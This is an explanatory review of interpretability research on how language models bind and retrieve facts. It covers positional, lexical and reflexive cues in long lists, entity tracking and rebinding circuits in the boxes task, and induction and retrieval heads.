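Two or three characters are easy to keep apart by order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied what happens with up to 20 groups, where a group is a set of items that belong together, such as Ann and the ale she loves. They distinguish three cues that the last token could use to find an answer:

- Positional retrieval uses the group's place in the list, such as "second group".
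- Lexical retrieval uses the queried word, such as "the group with Ann in it".
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer that comes from the answer word itself and leads back to it.

All three cues normally lead to the same word, so a correct answer can't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore built pairs of texts for which a single patch makes the cues disagree.

| | Original text | Second text |
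|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Group 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Group 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Group 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers take the residual stream vector at the last token of the second text and patch it into the original, just before the model retrieves its answer. In the second text, Ann is in group 2. If the vector encodes that position, the model should answer jam, which is in group 2 of the original. If it encodes the name Ann, the model should answer ale, because Ann loves ale in the original. If it encodes a pointer to pie, the model should answer pie. If the patch has no effect, the model still answers tea.

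Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten tasks, including identifying which object is in which box and which musician played what on which instrument. They tested all nine models on the box and music tasks, and two of the smaller models, gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it, on all ten.

With 20 groups, position controlled the answer almost completely when the copied vector referred to the first or last group, but it explained only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers matched the lexical or reflexive prediction. Those that matched none of the three predictions (positional, lexical or reflexive) came mostly from groups close to the one that position indicated, so the order code still worked in the middle of the list, but imprecisely.

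Similarly, a classifier trained on the activations easily identified the first and last groups but often confused the middle ones. This fits the continuous order code that Dai and colleagues found with seven boxes, because fitting more groups on the same scale leaves less distance between neighbours.

Longer lists also make longer texts, which could have caused the decline by itself. To check this, the researchers padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of the text with 20 groups. The results still depended mainly on the number of groups.

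### Why the model needs a reflexive pointer

The answer's position within its group determines which cue takes over in the middle of the list. For the question "What does Tim love?", the answer, "tea", comes after the name. An attention head at "tea" can copy the name from "Tim", so "tea" can be stored with the name as its address. A later query containing "Tim" will then find it.

The question "Who loves tea?" reverses the roles. The answer is now Tim, and when the model processed that name, it had not yet reached the word "tea". Attention only goes from right to left, so nothing about tea can get into the activations at "Tim", and a query containing "tea" has no matching address there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model takes a detour:

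1. The model makes a pointer to Tim at the name and copies it forward to "tea".
2. When "tea" appears in the question, the model looks back to the earlier "tea" and fetches this pointer.
3. The pointer moves on to the last token and leads the model back to "Tim".

Results from gemma-2-2b-it support this account. Blocking attention from the queried word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that can use lexical retrieval, accuracy was still 90% when the researchers blocked attention from the queried word to all the items in the list. Lexical retrieval can work without this attention because the question already contains the word it needs.

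The direction of attention rules out lexical retrieval for these questions, but it doesn't prove that the model uses a pointer. The model could instead store a copy of the name Tim at the word "tea" and pass it on directly. The patching experiment above doesn't distinguish these possibilities either, because a pointer to the answer and the answer itself would have the same effect.

To test whether the vector held a copy of the answer or a pointer to it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was a word missing from the original, for instance by making Ann love cod. A copied answer should make the model answer "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing in the original text to lead to. The model did not give the missing word. It did when the researchers patched one layer later, after retrieval, so the model can answer with words that are missing from the text.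 The vector must have contained a pointer before retrieval and the answer afterwards.

### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three cues in a formula that predicts the model's answers after a patch. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive cues indicate. The score of the candidate answer in group i is then

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

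N is the height of a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional cue also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. The expression 1{i = i_L} is 1 for the group with the lexical match and 0 for all others, which makes that cue exact, and the reflexive cue works in the same way. The w terms are weights, and the lexical and reflexive weights can differ from place to place. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in a list of n groups:

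σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

The researchers estimated the weights and the constants α, β and γ from the language model's answers.

The table applies the formula to the patched example, where i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. The weights, invented for illustration, are 5 for position, 2 for the lexical cue and 1 for the reflexive cue. With σ = 1, the bell curve has a height of 0.242 at a distance of one group. The score for ale is therefore 5 × 0.242 + 2 = 3.21. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

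| Candidate | Positional part, σ = 1 | Other cues | Score | Probability, σ = 1 | Probability, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1.21 | 2 (lexical) | 3.21 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| jam | 1.99 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| pie | 1.21 | 1 (reflexive) | 2.21 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| tea | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The last column uses the same weights with a narrower bell curve. Position then clearly has the most influence, and the most probable answer is jam. With the wider curve, the most probable answer is ale, although the lexical cue is no stronger. Similarly, when the order code is blurred in the middle of a long list, the other cues can determine the answer.

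The researchers ran the main test with gemma-2-2b-it on the music task. They made 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20 groups and averaged the resulting probabilities. They fitted the formula to 70% of the combinations and tested it on half of the rest. They measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities and 0 means no overlap.

| Prediction | Average similarity to the model |
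|---|---|
| All three cues | 0.95 |
| All three cues, with position limited to a single group | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive cues only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, limited to a single group | 0.44 |

Position alone does worse than a uniform guess because it puts all the probability on one group, which is often the wrong one. Removing the lexical cue hardly mattered when the answer came first in its group, but reduced similarity to 0.75 when it came last. Removing the reflexive cue had the opposite effect, with similarity at 0.69 when the answer came first and 0.92 when it came last. Both results are consistent with the argument about the direction of attention.

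The fit is good, but it describes averages over many patches, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The formula also treats the cues as independent, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw them interact. For example, when the lexical and positional cues indicated nearby groups, the lexical effect strengthened and the positional one weakened. The formula did about as well for qwen2.5-7b-it, with similarities between 0.92 and 0.95, and for a sports task. In Qwen, position alone did about as well as a uniform guess.

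### Filler text and facts in the middle

Real texts seldom list facts one after another, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues put neutral sentences between the groups in the box task, up to 500 tokens at a time, and tested gemma-2-2b-it again. The mixture of cues changed little at first, even when the text became ten times longer. With more filler, lexical retrieval weakened, the model relied slightly more on position, and the order code became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group, but it was stronger in the second half.

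The researchers suggest this might explain the lost-in-the-middle effect, in which models answer less accurately when the relevant information is near the middle of a long text. On their account, the lexical cue weakens as the text gets longer, and the remaining order code is too imprecise for the model to find a fact in the middle.

The match is only partial, because the order code was weakest for most of the first half, not around the centre. The experiment also measured which cue determined the answer after a patch, so explaining the effect would require linking changes in which cue the model used to its ordinary mistakes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present the idea only as a possibility.

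Training may also be responsible for the effect. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on two kinds of task, one requiring short-term memory and the other long-term memory. The effect emerged when the models learned both together, which suggests that it is an adaptation to the demands of training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through additional training on long texts. In texts of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had particular difficulty with facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through, and further training reduced this difficulty. These findings are compatible with a blurred order code, since training could make the code sharper or the lexical cue more robust.

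*An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) uses only mathematics to derive an advantage for the beginning and end of a text in an idealised transformer. The result holds only under certain conditions.

The effect isn't universal either. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) examined lists of instructions and found no consistent relationship between an instruction's position and how often models followed it. Models followed fewer instructions as the lists grew, but they generally followed those in the middle at least as often as the first or last. Following every instruction in a list doesn't require the model to find an item by its partner, so this result may be weak evidence about lookups.

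### The mixture depends on the architecture

All nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their place in the text. Many newer models vary the method from layer to layer. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 models and 29 tasks, with 20 groups in each text. Position was the most common of the three cues in all 13 models with uniform RoPE, but either the lexical or the reflexive cue was more common in all nine models with a mixed design. Position accounted for 65% of the answers that matched one of the cues in Qwen2.5 72B, the highest share, and 22% in Gemma-4 2B, the lowest.

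Because these models also differ in size and training data, Enouen and Galhotra compared three networks of 665 million parameters that other researchers had trained in the same way. The first had RoPE and full attention in every layer. The second also had RoPE in every layer, but half of its layers restricted attention to a window of 128 tokens. The third had the same windows but used RoPE only in the windowed layers. After training on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined in the box task was 0.30 for the first network, 0.40 for the second, and 0.14 for the third. Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers, not adding windows, therefore caused the shift away from positional answers.

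The design with RoPE only in windowed layers was better at finding several relevant facts in a long text, but worse at telling similar keys apart. A model can thus do well on one long-text memory test and badly on another because of the cues it relies on.

### What remains of the simple binding-ID picture

The simple binding-ID hypothesis says that only an item's content and its tag affect the answer. It worked for the short texts on which Feng and Steinhardt tested it. With two pairs, an order code is precise enough to identify the partner.

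A model needs more than the tag to look up partners in longer lists. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the lexical and reflexive signals at the stored items as well as at the last token, so in a long list Thailand would also carry information about the name Bob. That information depends on content and resembles direct binding, which Feng and Steinhardt treated as a separate mechanism. The newer results suggest that a model can use both kinds of link for the same fact. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers separate subspaces for order and for lexical matching in the part of the model that compares queries with keys, which supports this division.

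The cues also reinforce each other. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched the model so that position and one other cue indicated the same group, it consistently chose that group. When they patched in a name or a pointer with no match in the original text, the model relied on position alone, and its answers scattered around the indicated position. Exchanging only the order tags should therefore reverse fewer answers in a list of 20 pairs than it did with two, even if the model still produces the tags.

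## Tracking entities when the facts change

Suppose a text states that a coin is in box A and later adds, "Move the coin from box A to box B." The first statement is now false, but it remains in the text, and its keys and values remain in the cache. Whatever links the coin to box A therefore still exists when the model is asked where the coin is. A model that simply looks up the box paired with the coin can find either box B or the outdated answer, box A.

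The model could get this example right by using the latest sentence about the coin. That rule fails if the next sentence is "Swap the contents of box B and box C". The coin is then in box C, although no sentence mentions the coin and box C together. To find it, the model has to combine all three sentences and apply the move before the swap.

### The boxes task

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, devised the boxes task, which later studies of the internal mechanism adopted. Each text describes seven boxes, each holding up to three objects, and then up to 12 operations that put an object into a box, remove one or move one to another box. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Its answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others.

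The table follows a short example from their paper, showing only the boxes that matter.

| Text so far | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | book | apple | brain | empty |
| Move the book into Box 2 | empty | apple, book | brain | empty |
| Put the bell into Box 4 | empty | apple, book | brain, bell | empty |
| Move the bell and the brain into Box 5 | empty | apple, book | empty | bell, brain |

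Box 4 ends up empty, although the last sentence doesn't mention it. The model can only infer this if it connects the bell and the brain with the sentences in which they were placed there.

Kim and Schuster wanted to prevent models from guessing the answer from single words. For example, they left out any operation that empties a whole box, because a model could ignore everything that came before such an operation. An earlier experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) had this weakness. It used texts about beakers of coloured liquid, and probes recovered the correct contents from the models' activations about 75% of the time. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the results and found that 87.6% of the cases required no real tracking, because the beaker had never changed or was empty at the end. In the remaining cases, the probes were right 3.1% of the time.

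Each operation in the boxes task changes at most two boxes, so a model that ignores the operations will still be right about many boxes. Kim and Schuster therefore scored the changed boxes separately and compared the models with a baseline that picks objects at random from the clauses that mention the box. GPT-3 and two versions of Flan-T5 mostly repeated the opening description. GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) consistently beat the baseline, and its accuracy was still above 25% after seven operations on the same box.

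GPT-3.5 had more trouble with a variant that includes sentences like "Move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3". Its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew. These sentences don't name the objects, so the model can't find the relevant facts just by searching for an object's name.

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of computer code, and Kim and Schuster suggested that this helped because programs require keeping track of variables. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested this idea on the DeepSeek, Gemma and Llama 2 models. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) disputes that models need so much code or so many parameters. It used more natural stories, in which readers have to infer the changes. Models did far better on these than earlier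 research had suggested, while people were far from perfect. The boxes task may therefore understate how well models follow ordinary stories. It is still useful for studying mechanisms because researchers can change one operation without changing the rest of the text.

### A circuit for facts that stay the same

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) first traced the mechanism in a simplified version of the task that kept the seven boxes but left out all the operations. A text might begin "The apple is in Box F" and end "Box F contains the". The object comes before the box in the description and after it in the question, so the model can't answer by continuing a matching stretch of text.

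The researchers used path patching to find the attention heads responsible in Llama-7B. For each text they made a second one with different objects, box labels and question, and they patched the connections one at a time. A sharp fall in the probability of the right object marked the connection as important. They started with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looked for the heads that feed into those, and so on. This procedure gave 90 heads, of which 72 remained after the researchers dropped those that contributed little. The heads form four groups, listed here in the order in which information passes through them:

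1. Structure reader heads collect information from the phrase that first mentions the queried box.
2. Position detector heads, at the box's label in the question, pick up the position of the right object.
3. Position transmitter heads carry this position to the last token.
4. Value fetcher heads use the position to attend to the object and copy its name into the answer.

The last two steps work like a lookback, with the object's position as the pointer. To check that the middle groups carry a position rather than a name, Prakash and colleagues patched activations from a text with a question about its third box into a text with a question about its first. The model then output the third object in the text that received the patch. The role of the structure readers is less certain because none of the tests identified what they pass on. The researchers named them after the words they attend to.

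The researchers also tested the circuit in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. They replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit's 72 with their averages and measured accuracy again. Random guessing among the seven objects would give an accuracy of 0.14.

| Model | Additional training | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
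| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, changing a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, changing all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 0.01. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit that already exists. One result that supports this is that copying the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B was enough to raise its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. However, when the researchers searched for circuits in the two arithmetic models themselves, they found about 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so fine-tuning kept the same mechanism but more than doubled the number of heads in it.

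The objects in this experiment never move, so the circuit explains how a model finds an object in a fixed description but not what the model does when a later sentence contradicts that description.

### Three possible algorithms

A transformer can't literally overwrite what it stored at an earlier position. It could, however, write the new state at a later position and read only that. There are at least three ways to get the right answer after a change:

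- Overwriting: after each operation, the model works out the new contents of the boxes and stores them at that point in the text. The question then only requires reading the latest version.
- Gathering: the model leaves each statement as it is. When the question names a box, the model collects all the relevant statements and operations together.
- Rebinding: the objects keep their original tags. When the question names a box, the model uses the operation to replace that box's tag with another one and fetches the object that carries it.

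Take a text in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, with tags 0, 1 and 2. The text then says to swap the items of Box R and Box S, and the question asks what Box R contains. With rebinding, a swap of the boxes with tags i and j defines a rule for changing any tag k:

ρ(k) = j if k = i; i if k = j; k otherwise

For Box R, the rule changes tag 0 to tag 1, and the model retrieves the sock from the first part of the text. It therefore doesn't need to record that the sock is now in Box R.

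Patching can distinguish these algorithms because they use different parts of the text.

| Algorithm | Effect of patching the end of the swap sentence | Effect of patching the sock's first mention in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Changes the answers about all boxes | None, since the model reads the new state |
| Gathering | Changes only what this operation contributes | Changes the answer |
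| Rebinding | Changes at most the answers about the swapped boxes | Changes the answer |

In both gathering and rebinding, the model recomputes the state when it reaches the question. A researcher can tell them apart by changing the tag that the model looks for at that point. If the model rebinds, it should name whichever object has the new tag in the original description.

### The rebinding circuit

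*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested whether four instruction-tuned models use overwriting or rebinding: Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B. Each text had three boxes and one swap, like the example above.

The first experiment patched the residual stream at each position and layer in Gemma2-9B. The sock's first mention still affected the answer in later layers, so the model retrieved the object from that mention. Information about the boxes took a different route, from the swap sentence through the question to the last token. If the model had stored a new state after the swap, information about the sock should have reached the answer through its new box.

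Oh and Demberg also tested whether the model represents the complete new state of the boxes at the full stop after the swap sentence. They patched that token with activations from a text with a different swap outcome and asked about each of the three boxes. For comparison, they patched the colon after "Answer", where the model is about to respond. Patching the full stop affected the answer for only one box, while patching the colon had a stronger effect for all three. The results were similar with five boxes and an additional swap.

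The comparison with the colon is weak evidence, because the result has to reach the last token whatever algorithm the model uses. The narrow effect at the full stop is more informative, since patching a stored state of the whole scene should have changed all three answers. But the patch replaced only one token, so it could have missed a state that the model spreads over several words of the swap sentence.

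To find the heads involved, Oh and Demberg used path patching in five rounds and then removed heads that contributed less than 1%. They interpreted the result with the help of the 2024 circuit but selected the heads independently. Their five groups, again in the order in which information flows, are:

1. Binding anchor heads write information about the box and its tag into the residual stream.
2. Swap position transmitter heads pass this information on through the swap.
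3. Position updater heads use it to attend to the box position with the new tag.
4. Dereferencer heads read the new tag and bring it to the last token.
5. Answer retriever heads use the tag to attend to the object and raise its score.

In the next table, a model is correct if it gives the right object the highest score among the candidates, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.33.

| Model | Whole model | Circuit alone | Random heads | Heads in the circuit |
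|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 38 of 672 (5.7%) |
| Gemma3-12B | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 83 of 768 (10.8%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 42 of 672 (6.3%) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 40 of 1,024 (3.9%) |

Oh and Demberg summarise the size as 3 to 10% of the model's components, but they counted only attention heads. The five groups are a general scheme, and not every model kept all of them. Gemma2-9B and Llama3.2-3B had no binding anchor heads left after the last step, possibly because the residual stream already contained the information.

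The dereferencer heads are the main evidence for rebinding. In two tests on Gemma2-9B, Oh and Demberg copied only these heads' attention patterns from a second text into the first. In one test, the second text listed Box S before Box R, so the right answer about Box R after the swap had tag 0. In the first text, tag 0 belongs to the rabbit, and the rabbit's score rose by 6.79. In the control test, the second text kept the same boxes and swap but used different objects, including an egg, and the egg's score rose by only 0.26. The copied patterns had therefore carried the location of the answer rather than the identity of the object.

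The researchers then changed the tags in the heads' queries and keys. They estimated each tag's direction by averaging over many texts, as Feng and Steinhardt had done for stored names and countries. If these heads match tags, changing only the query or only the keys should redirect attention, and changing both should cancel out. The table gives the share of cases in which the heads' strongest attention moved to an item with the other tag.

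| Change | Gemma2-9B | Gemma3-12B | Llama3.2-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 6% | 8% | 5% | 12% |
| Query only | 47% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Keys only | 31% | 14% | 30% | 36% |
| Both | 12% | 8% | 34% | 27% |

Only Gemma2-9B follows the prediction clearly. The effects in Gemma3-12B are small, and in the Llama models the query hardly matters and the two changes don't cancel. Oh and Demberg conclude that the Llama models carry the tag mainly in the keys. They may be right, but the detailed account of how a tag selects an object still rests largely on evidence from one model. There is broader evidence that models postpone the work until the question is asked.

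### Gathering operations and marking removed objects

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the original operations of the boxes task: put, remove and move. They used Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B without additional training on the task.

The researchers first trained probes on the activations at the last token before the answer. One set was trained to predict which box each object was in, regardless of which box the question asked about. In CodeLlama-13B, the accuracy of these probes for the objects in the text stayed below 0.3, compared with about 0.12 for guessing. Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the queried box reached almost 0.9, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The last token therefore represents the contents of the queried box and little about the others. The researchers also looked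 for updated contents at the operations themselves and did not find them.

The model could still go through the operations one by one at the last token, with an early layer computing the box's contents after the first operation and a later layer computing them after the next. Tang and colleagues tested this with linear probes for each earlier state of the box. If the model worked this way, earlier states should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, but they were not. The researchers conclude that the model combines the operations in parallel, though linear probes could have missed a state that the model encodes nonlinearly.

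When a sentence puts a new object into a box, the model processes that sentence much like another line of the opening description. Tang and colleagues traced the heads responsible and found four groups with the same roles as in the 2024 circuit. The heads that fetch the object and carry its position were partly the same for both kinds of sentence, while those that link objects to boxes were mostly different. Both sets of heads used the same directions in the residual stream to pass on positions.

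Removing an object is harder to explain, because the model must avoid outputting a name that is still in the text. Tang and colleagues found that the model marks the object's name in the removal sentence with a "remove tag", which later lowers the object's rank among the possible answers. Probes could read the tag at the object's name and at the box's label. When the researchers erased it at the name in early layers, the model output the removed object again. Erasing it at the label had no effect, so the model doesn't use the information there.

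A tag on the object alone doesn't identify the box, so the model should suppress the object everywhere. The original boxes task can't reveal this error, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three new tests. The last two columns give the share of answers that wrongly left out the object.

| Opening facts | Operations | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
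|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3 | Remove the hat from Box 0 | Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill | Remove the pill from Box 0 | Box 3 | 56% | 27% |
| The peach is in Box 1 | Remove it, then put it in Box 0 | Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The hat example is slightly unnatural because it involves removing something that isn't there, but the example with two pills is ordinary. In these two tests, erasing the tag at the best single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures. It worked less well for the returning peach (24% and 50%), where the model also has to recognise which operation came last. Llama-3.1-70B nearly always got the peach test right without any erasure, so larger models may handle order in a way that the tag doesn't explain.

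According to Tang and colleagues, the model combines both mechanisms to handle a move. It adds a remove tag to the object and links the object to its new box.

### Where the two 2026 studies agree

Both studies find that models leave the original description in place, do most of the processing when the question names a box, and take the object from a place where the text mentions it, not from an updated list of contents. But Oh and Demberg describe the next step as a change of tag, while Tang and colleagues describe a collection of objects, some of which the model suppresses.

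The wording of the operations probably explains much of this difference. A sentence like "Remove the jar from Box 2" names the object, so the model can attach a signal to the word "jar". A sentence that swaps the contents of two boxes names no object, so the model has to work with the boxes. The studies also tested different models, although both included some from the Gemma and Llama families. A single model might therefore use gathering for named objects and rebinding for swaps.

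Rebinding gets harder with a second swap. Suppose the text swaps the items in Box R and Box S, then those in Box S and Box T. To find what is in Box T, the model has to trace the swaps backwards. The item came from Box S, and before that from Box R, so it is the rabbit. Tracing Box T through the swaps in text order would wrongly lead to the sock. Oh and Demberg added a second swap only as a distraction, so their circuit doesn't explain how a model handles such a chain.

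Long chains may also require more layers. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (2024) made the boxes task harder by using 32 operations, moving objects without naming them and leaving half of the boxes empty, so that each object moved more often. The paper argues mathematically that such long chains of updates are difficult for standard transformers.

### Sequences of swaps as permutations

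A swap is a simple permutation, or rearrangement of a fixed set of items. Researchers use permutations to study state tracking because every operation matters and the order of operations can change the result. In the example above, the two swaps together move the item in Box R to Box T, the item in Box S to Box R, and the item in Box T to Box S. This is true whatever the boxes contain, so a model can work out the combined effect before it knows the contents.

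Permutations are also associative, which means the grouping doesn't matter as long as the order stays the same. For four swaps a, b, c and d, a model could combine a with b and c with d at the same time, then combine the two results. Eight swaps would take three such rounds, and sixteen would take four. A transformer could use successive layers for the rounds, so it would need far fewer layers than swaps.

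In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas studied permutations of this kind. According to Tang and colleagues, that work fine-tuned toy models, which learned to combine the permutations through their layers. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence of states in CodeLlama-13B or Llama-3.1-70B. They suspect that intermediate states are less necessary in the boxes task because the operations name the objects. Another difference is that only the toy models were trained specifically on permutations. The two results are compatible, since a transformer can learn to combine changes step by step, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so in every text.

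### Evidence for a carried state

A recent experiment suggests that models carry some updated information forward. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave Gemma-4-26B texts in which objects change places in two swaps. They kept the words of each text the same but replaced the activations at the last swap, from layer 8 upwards, with activations from a text whose first swap was different. If the model waited until the question and then worked everything out from the individual sentences, the activations at the last swap should contain little information about the first.

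The model's answers moved towards the locations in the other text in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13% to 39% after a sham edit. Its answers about the first swap were still correct in all 48 texts of every condition, so general disruption doesn't explain the shift. The activations at the last swap must therefore contain information about the result of both operations. The effect is far from complete, though, and the ranges for the real and sham edits overlap. Dai and Fan ran this test on object locations in only one model.

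The carried information also seems fragile. In the same model, tracking broke down at three or more swaps, although the model could still report the latest swap and use a list of locations supplied in the text. When the researchers let the model reason in writing before answering, it went back over the text and reached the original answer in 38 of the 39 cases where the replacement had changed it. Of 13 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, 12 could track longer sequences of swaps with it, by a median factor of 4.6. Writing down the new locations after each swap means a model no longer has to combine the whole history at once.

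When models answer immediately, the evidence suggests that they keep the old facts rather than overwriting them, store some information about each change, and work out the current contents of a box mainly when the question names it. This description is probably incomplete, because Dai and Fan found that at least one model passes on part of an updated state before the question. No experiment has yet found an ordinary language model that keeps a full record of all the boxes, updates it after every operation and uses it to answer.

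## Retrieval heads and copying from long contexts

The circuits that track objects end with attention heads that find an object's name in the text and copy it into the answer. In the boxes task, the name is only a few sentences back, but language models can also copy a fact from tens of thousands of tokens earlier. Researchers found the heads that do this, called retrieval heads, by building on work about a simpler kind of copying.

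### Induction heads

If a text mentions "Dolores Park" and the word "Dolores" appears again later, a language model will probably predict "Park". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attributed this ability to induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already occurred. They work together with a head in an earlier layer:

1. The earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Park" holds a record that "Dolores" came before it.
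2. When "Dolores" appears again, the induction head's query matches this record, and the head attends to "Park".
3. The induction head raises the score of "Park" as the next token.

These steps don't depend on what the words mean, so researchers can find induction heads with random text. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used a sequence of N = 1,000 common tokens followed by an exact repeat. The induction score of a head is

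I = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), for i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. The first token of the sequence stands at positions 1 and 1,001. For this token, the sum includes the weight from position 1,001 to position 2, which holds the token that came next the first time. A head that always puts all its weight on the right token scores 1.

A head's high score doesn't mean the model depends on it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five strongest induction heads from each of several models and measured how much of its advantage on repeated text each model lost. The loss ranged from 3.6% in GPT-2-large to 63.7%, so other heads can do much of what the removed heads did.

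Induction heads are only part of how models use context. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that learning a task from a few examples depends more on function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirmed this in three models, but found that removing induction heads harmed predictions more for tokens later in a text. This may be because later tokens have more preceding text to copy from.

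An induction head works only if the current token has appeared earlier in the context. At the start of an answer, the current token may be a colon or a question mark, and matching it to an earlier one wouldn't lead to the relevant fact.

### The needle test and the retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy from any part of a long text, depending on the question. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long text about other things (the haystack). One needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day as the best thing to do in San Francisco. The model then has to answer a question about it. The researchers scored the heads as follows:

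1. They prepared three combinations of question, needle and haystack for each model, and checked that the model couldn't answer from general knowledge.
2. They used 20 haystack lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and inserted the needle at 10 different depths in each, which gave about 600 tests per model.
3. For every token of the answer, they recorded which position in the text received the most attention from each head.
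4. They counted the token as copied by a head if this position was inside the needle and held the same token that the model was generating.
5. They calculated the share of the needle's tokens that the head copied and averaged it over all tests.

In symbols, if k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens that the head copied, its score on one test is

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

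The vertical bars stand for the number of tokens in a set. In the invented example below, the needle is "Eat one sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day". It has ten tokens if each word counts as one, and the model repeats it correctly.

| Token generated | Where the head attends most | Copied? |
|---|---|---|
| Eat | "Eat" in the needle | Yes |
| one | First token of the text | No |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
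| in | "in" elsewhere in the haystack | No |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Dolores" in the needle | No |
| on | First token of the text | No |
| a | First token of the text | No |
| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | Yes |
| day | "sunny" in the needle | No |

The head copied four of the ten tokens, so it scores 0.4 on this test. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1. If this head scored 0.4 on a third of the tests and zero on the rest, it would average 0.13 and qualify.

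A head gets credit only if its highest attention weight is on the right token, so a head that puts 0.45 of its attention there and 0.50 on the first token of the text gets none. An ordinary induction head can get credit for most of the needle, because once the model has written "Dolores", the head attends to "Park" in the needle and meets both conditions. Retrieval heads and induction heads therefore overlap under this definition, although Wu and colleagues think their functions differ. Yang and colleagues also use the name "retrieval heads", but for heads that complete short patterns, and they did not use this score to identify them.

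### How many heads qualify and when they are active

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. Between 45% and 73% of a model's heads scored zero, and another 25% to 52% scored below 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% scored higher.

Further training largely preserved these heads. The researchers compared base models with versions trained further on long texts or conversations, and with a mixture-of-experts version. Head scores in a base model and its variants correlated above 0.8, while the correlation between model families was below 0.1. The fifth head in layer 10 of one network has no special relationship to the head in the same position in another, so the low correlation between families doesn't mean that they retrieve facts in different ways.

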